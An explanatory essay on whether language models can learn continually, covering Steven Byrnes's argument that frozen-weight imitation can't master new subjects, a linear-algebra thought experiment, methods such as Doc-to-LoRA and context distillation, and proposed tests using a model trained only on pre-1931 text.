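GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC Prize's games as it played, while its weights stayed fixed. Each game's rules could fit on a page of notes. Learning a new science takes a person months or years, and by the end she can use ideas that meant nothing to her at the start. Peter Voss's definition of AGI requires this kind of learning, which researchers call continual learning. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it.

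### Imitating a learner

One of Byrnes's examples is a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After a move, the program computes how wrong the estimate was:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the program just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than expected, and the program changes the weights to raise its estimate. Each change starts from the weights left by the previous one, and after millions of changes the program plays well without having seen an expert play.

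Suppose a transformer trains on a record of the Atari program's moves as the program improves from random play. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue the record one predicted move at a time. Byrnes doesn't expect its play to keep improving for another ten million moves until it far surpasses anything in the record, even if its input has room for all those moves. To do that, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activity what the Atari program does by changing its own weights millions of times.

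Byrnes makes the same claim about people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after he has studied introductory category theory for a month. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate Joe's learning during that month, or at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could master a new subject after training, because it could consider every possible program and find the one used by the learner it imitates. Training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform. Byrnes accepts that these include a few steps of learning, citing 2022 work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues on how in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight changes. He therefore allows that future models might match a sealed room of human geniuses for a minute, but not for a hundred years.

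Several commenters replied that this objection applies to transformers rather than to imitation. A network that carries a huge internal state from step to step could store another learner's weights in that state and update them. Byrnes agreed that such a network could exist, but he strongly doubts that training would ever find it or that anyone could afford to run it. He also agreed that if programmers specified a family of learning programs, imitation could in principle select the one that matched a given teacher. He expects continual learning to come from code that changes weights during use, and doubts that a fixed network can do the same job.

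Byrnes says that readers shouldn't infer that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He leaves open whether a system that repeatedly retrains a language model could learn continually. But he doubts that models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help. In the discussion, he extends the claim to reinforcement learning, which he thinks can't teach a fixed network to keep learning either. Without that extension, the argument would apply only to base models.

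### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes's thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that transform them). For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (2 + 1, 1 + 2), or (3, 3). Since this is three times the original vector, (1, 1) is called an eigenvector of the matrix. In general, v is an eigenvector of M if it isn't all zeros and, for some number λ,

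Mv = λv

A reader who doesn't know what M and v are, or how to multiply them, can't use this definition. Later chapters of a textbook define further concepts in terms of eigenvectors.

Developers could test whether a model can master a new subject after training by removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's input, give it unlimited room for notes, and see whether it could answer hard questions that the books don't answer and take the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't, but nobody has tried this test.

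Byrnes's reason is that the model starts each forward pass with weights that contain no linear algebra. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, so the network would have to work through these ideas in order in each pass. He thinks it would run out of layers before it finished. The model's notes wouldn't help, because at the next pass they would be more text about concepts it doesn't have. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads. Even if she could send her finished notebook back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

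In the best reply in the discussion, a commenter pointed out that written notes remove the limit on sequential steps. The model could write several explanations of a matrix and go back to whichever one helped. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that suit its own early layers. The program running the model also stores vectors computed for earlier tokens, and the commenter argued that these can serve much the same purpose as changed weights.

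Byrnes answered that the textbooks already explain matrices well, so adding the model's notes only makes the textbook longer. He thinks no textbook, however long, could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that hadn't been trained on linear algebra. Stored activity doesn't remove this limit, because information can move from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token.

Byrnes is right about the stored activity, though his phrase "with fresh eyes" exaggerates the problem. When the model writes its next token, layer 40 can use the results of the previous 39 layers' processing of every page. But stored activity can't add more layers of processing. The model can add them by writing tokens, though each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a token holds at most log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits, so 10,000 tokens of notes hold at most 22 kilobytes.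 This is tiny compared with a network's weights, but the main definitions and theorems of a first course would fit.

It is still disputed whether a model has to grasp eigenvectors as a whole in a single pass, or only enough to take the next small step. Small steps are enough for calculation, since a model that has been told how to multiply can check whether Mv = λv one line at a time. Byrnes accepts this, but says that a model could follow such rules without understanding them, as it could follow the rules of any computer. To extend the subject, a model must also choose a promising step. How much it has to grasp at once to do so is an open question, and Byrnes offers a strong intuition but no proof.

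He also cites indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and models tend to fail in large private codebases with many interlocking parts. This evidence fits his view, but it fits equally well with the weaker view that models learn less from their input than from training, a view his main opponent in the discussion accepted.

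Another commenter objected that models can now do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, which must involve some learning. Byrnes replied that someone who had read code day and night for a century could do those tasks without learning anything new. That may be true, but then success in a subject covered by the training text can't be evidence against his view. A fair test needs a subject the model has never read about, which is why he removes linear algebra from the training text.

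### Ideas and the ability that produced them

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the person who has it arrived at it herself, even if others had it first. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, but he argues that language models take the concept from people who already have it.

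Like Steve Newman, Benson-Tilsen complains that writing leaves out the false starts. He adds that people couldn't include them even if they tried. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have described how they think, but people can't observe much of what their minds do during discovery. Training a model on the results therefore doesn't teach it the process of discovery.

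Demski partly agreed, because a model had explained textbook category theory to him without any error he could find, then made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. But he thought creativity comes in degrees and models had a little of it. He cited a study by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. For example, a model trained on pairs such as f(2) = 7 and f(5) = 16 might write that f multiplies its input by 3 and adds 1.

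Benson-Tilsen replied that such a model already has the concepts it needs and learns only which of them the name "f" stands for. This seems right for multiplying by 3 and adding 1. But the concept of an eigenvector is also a combination of simpler ideas, so combining old concepts is hard to distinguish from inventing a new one. Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever models can't yet do.

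They also disagreed about how much text a model needs. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Demski said the best of these models reached GPT-2's level, which he had once thought impossible for transformers. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski attributed the gap to small budgets. The result shows that transformers can learn grammar from much less text than developers usually give them, but it doesn't show that they can form new concepts.

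Demski expected that models trained to prove harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent abstractions as they reasoned. Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years they wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. Models have since produced new proofs, some of them checked by a program. These proofs don't settle the matter, because proving a known conjecture may not require a new concept, and checking a proof doesn't show whether its concepts are interesting.

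Demski also argued that AI could advance quickly even if models invented nothing, as long as they could find, combine and implement every existing idea about AI while people supplied the creativity. This is a good reply to the claim that a model must master new subjects by itself before it can contribute to AGI, but it doesn't show that models are close to general intelligence. By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

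### Turning documents into weight changes

If Byrnes is right that lasting understanding has to be in the weights, developers could change the weights after each new document. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins a network's performance on old ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced this problem. Large models go through several very different stages of training, and this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

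It argues that cumulative learning is a bigger weakness. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new one may improve her grasp of the old ones. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they don't learn a completely new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest.

Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, is a fast way of changing weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small correction. If W is a matrix of weights with d rows and d columns, the corrected matrix is

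W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Developers normally find A and B by gradient descent. Sakana instead trained a second network to read a document and produce the correction directly, in effect guessing where thousands of training steps would have led.

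A commenter offered Doc-to-LoRA to Byrnes as a sign that language models are catching up with people. Byrnes didn't think it qualified, because he meant learning that can build on itself all the way from ignorance to expertise. Storing a document is only a first step toward that. Doc-to-LoRA also falls outside his thought experiment, which keeps the weights fixed, so its success wouldn't refute his prediction about notes.

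Another method, context distillation, trains a model to make the same predictions without a document as it makes with the document in its input. This can transfer to the weights only what the model was able to learn from the document in its input, so distilling a linear algebra textbook won't help a model that can't understand any of it.

But a model might not have to understand the whole book at once. It could read the chapter on matrices, which requires little beyond arithmetic, and distil what it learned into its weights. It would then already know about matrices when it reached the chapter on eigenvectors, so Byrnes's worry about running out of layers would largely disappear. If this worked, it would be continual learning by his own standard, because a program would be changing the weights as the model studied. Whether it would work depends on cumulative learning, which current models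 do badly.

Some companies already update their models' weights using data from users. Cursor, which makes programming software, has retrained its Composer model on users' coding sessions as often as every five hours. The model does learn during deployment, but it mostly learns better habits in a field it already knows well.

### Notes and memory in long-running agents

Most deployed agents rely on notes. Coding agents read files of instructions and lessons at the start of each session, and chat programs store facts about their users. A developer can inspect and delete these notes, and they can't damage the model's other skills.

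Such notes work well for facts, but they lose a lot. Demski describes how Claude had to summarise its history frequently to free up room when it played Pokémon. The summaries didn't show that it was going round in circles, so it kept repeating itself. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that notes leave out useful information, since it scored much higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its notes.

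Astra's success is good evidence that a current model can use its input to build up knowledge of something new. Learning a game still falls well short of learning linear algebra, because a game's concepts don't build on one another in many layers. A player may discover that a switch opens a door and that a guard patrols the corridor behind it, but she can understand both facts with ideas she already has. A longer memory doesn't obviously help her understand something that requires ideas she lacks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that a model can fit only a limited number of notes into its input.

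A 2025 method called Cartridges stores a collection of documents in a more compact form. Researchers train a small set of vectors so that the model's predictions with them match those it would make after reading the full text. This saves memory, but the goal is only to match what the model gets from reading.

### Tests of learning during use

Ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do when the test begins. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, complains that people talk about how smart agents are rather than how much they learn. His talk on benchmarks for continual learning discusses efficiency in SQL, a language for querying databases, and concept drift, in which the patterns an agent has learned stop holding. Such tests measure improvement with practice, as Byrnes's argument requires, but SQL isn't a new subject for a model that has already read a lot of it.

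Research on imitating learners is more relevant to the first part of his argument. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents and reported that the transformers had learned to improve by trial and error with their weights fixed. Byrnes is sceptical of this and of later papers like it. In one that he discussed with a commenter, the model reached high scores in far fewer games than the agent it was trained to imitate. But it had probably seen that agent's later, better games in training, so it could have copied the strategies in them without learning how to discover new ones.

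Byrnes proposed cutting off the training record well before the teacher has learned to play its best, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything in the record. The commenter, who had first taken the paper's graph as evidence that it does, agreed that he had misread the graph.

Weaker evidence suggests that imitation can teach some learning. One commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method of choosing among slot machines, which balances each machine's average payout against how seldom it has been tried. The network had trained on runs of 50 rounds but kept learning successfully up to round 100. This method stores only a count and an average for each machine, while the Atari program's knowledge is spread over all its weights.

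According to another commenter, a larger system called OmniRL was trained on randomly generated decision problems and then improved with practice on unfamiliar benchmark tasks, though it did no better than good agents trained specifically for those tasks. These results suggest that a fixed network can learn a simple way of learning, but neither involves a subject whose concepts build on one another.

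### A model from 1930

The easiest way to get a model that has never read about a subject is to train one on old text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), the training data consisted of 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The model's output expresses doubt that there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

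Levine and colleagues used the New York Times's "On This Day" entries to measure how surprising later events are to the model. This tests what it can foresee but gives little evidence of what it could learn. They also fine-tuned a conversational version on questions and answers drawn from reference works of the same period, which helps to keep modern knowledge out (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

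Talkie can't serve as Byrnes's model without changes, because mathematicians were writing about matrices in the 1850s. But its training text contains no programming languages and nothing on the structure of DNA. Researchers could put a modern programming textbook into its input, let it take notes, and set it problems that need several of the book's ideas at once. They could then train a copy on the textbook and compare the two. If only the copy succeeded, that would be considerable evidence for Byrnes's view that understanding has to be in the weights.

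Failure by both would mean less, because a model of Talkie's size may be too weak to learn a hard subject from a book. DeepSeek used about 57 times as many tokens to train R1's base model as were used to train Talkie's. Success from notes alone would be more informative, because Byrnes's argument implies that even a much stronger model should fail once the new concepts are deep enough. Beginner programming may not be deep enough, so a full test would also have to cover ideas that make sense only after several earlier chapters, and then require the model to produce something that isn't in the book.
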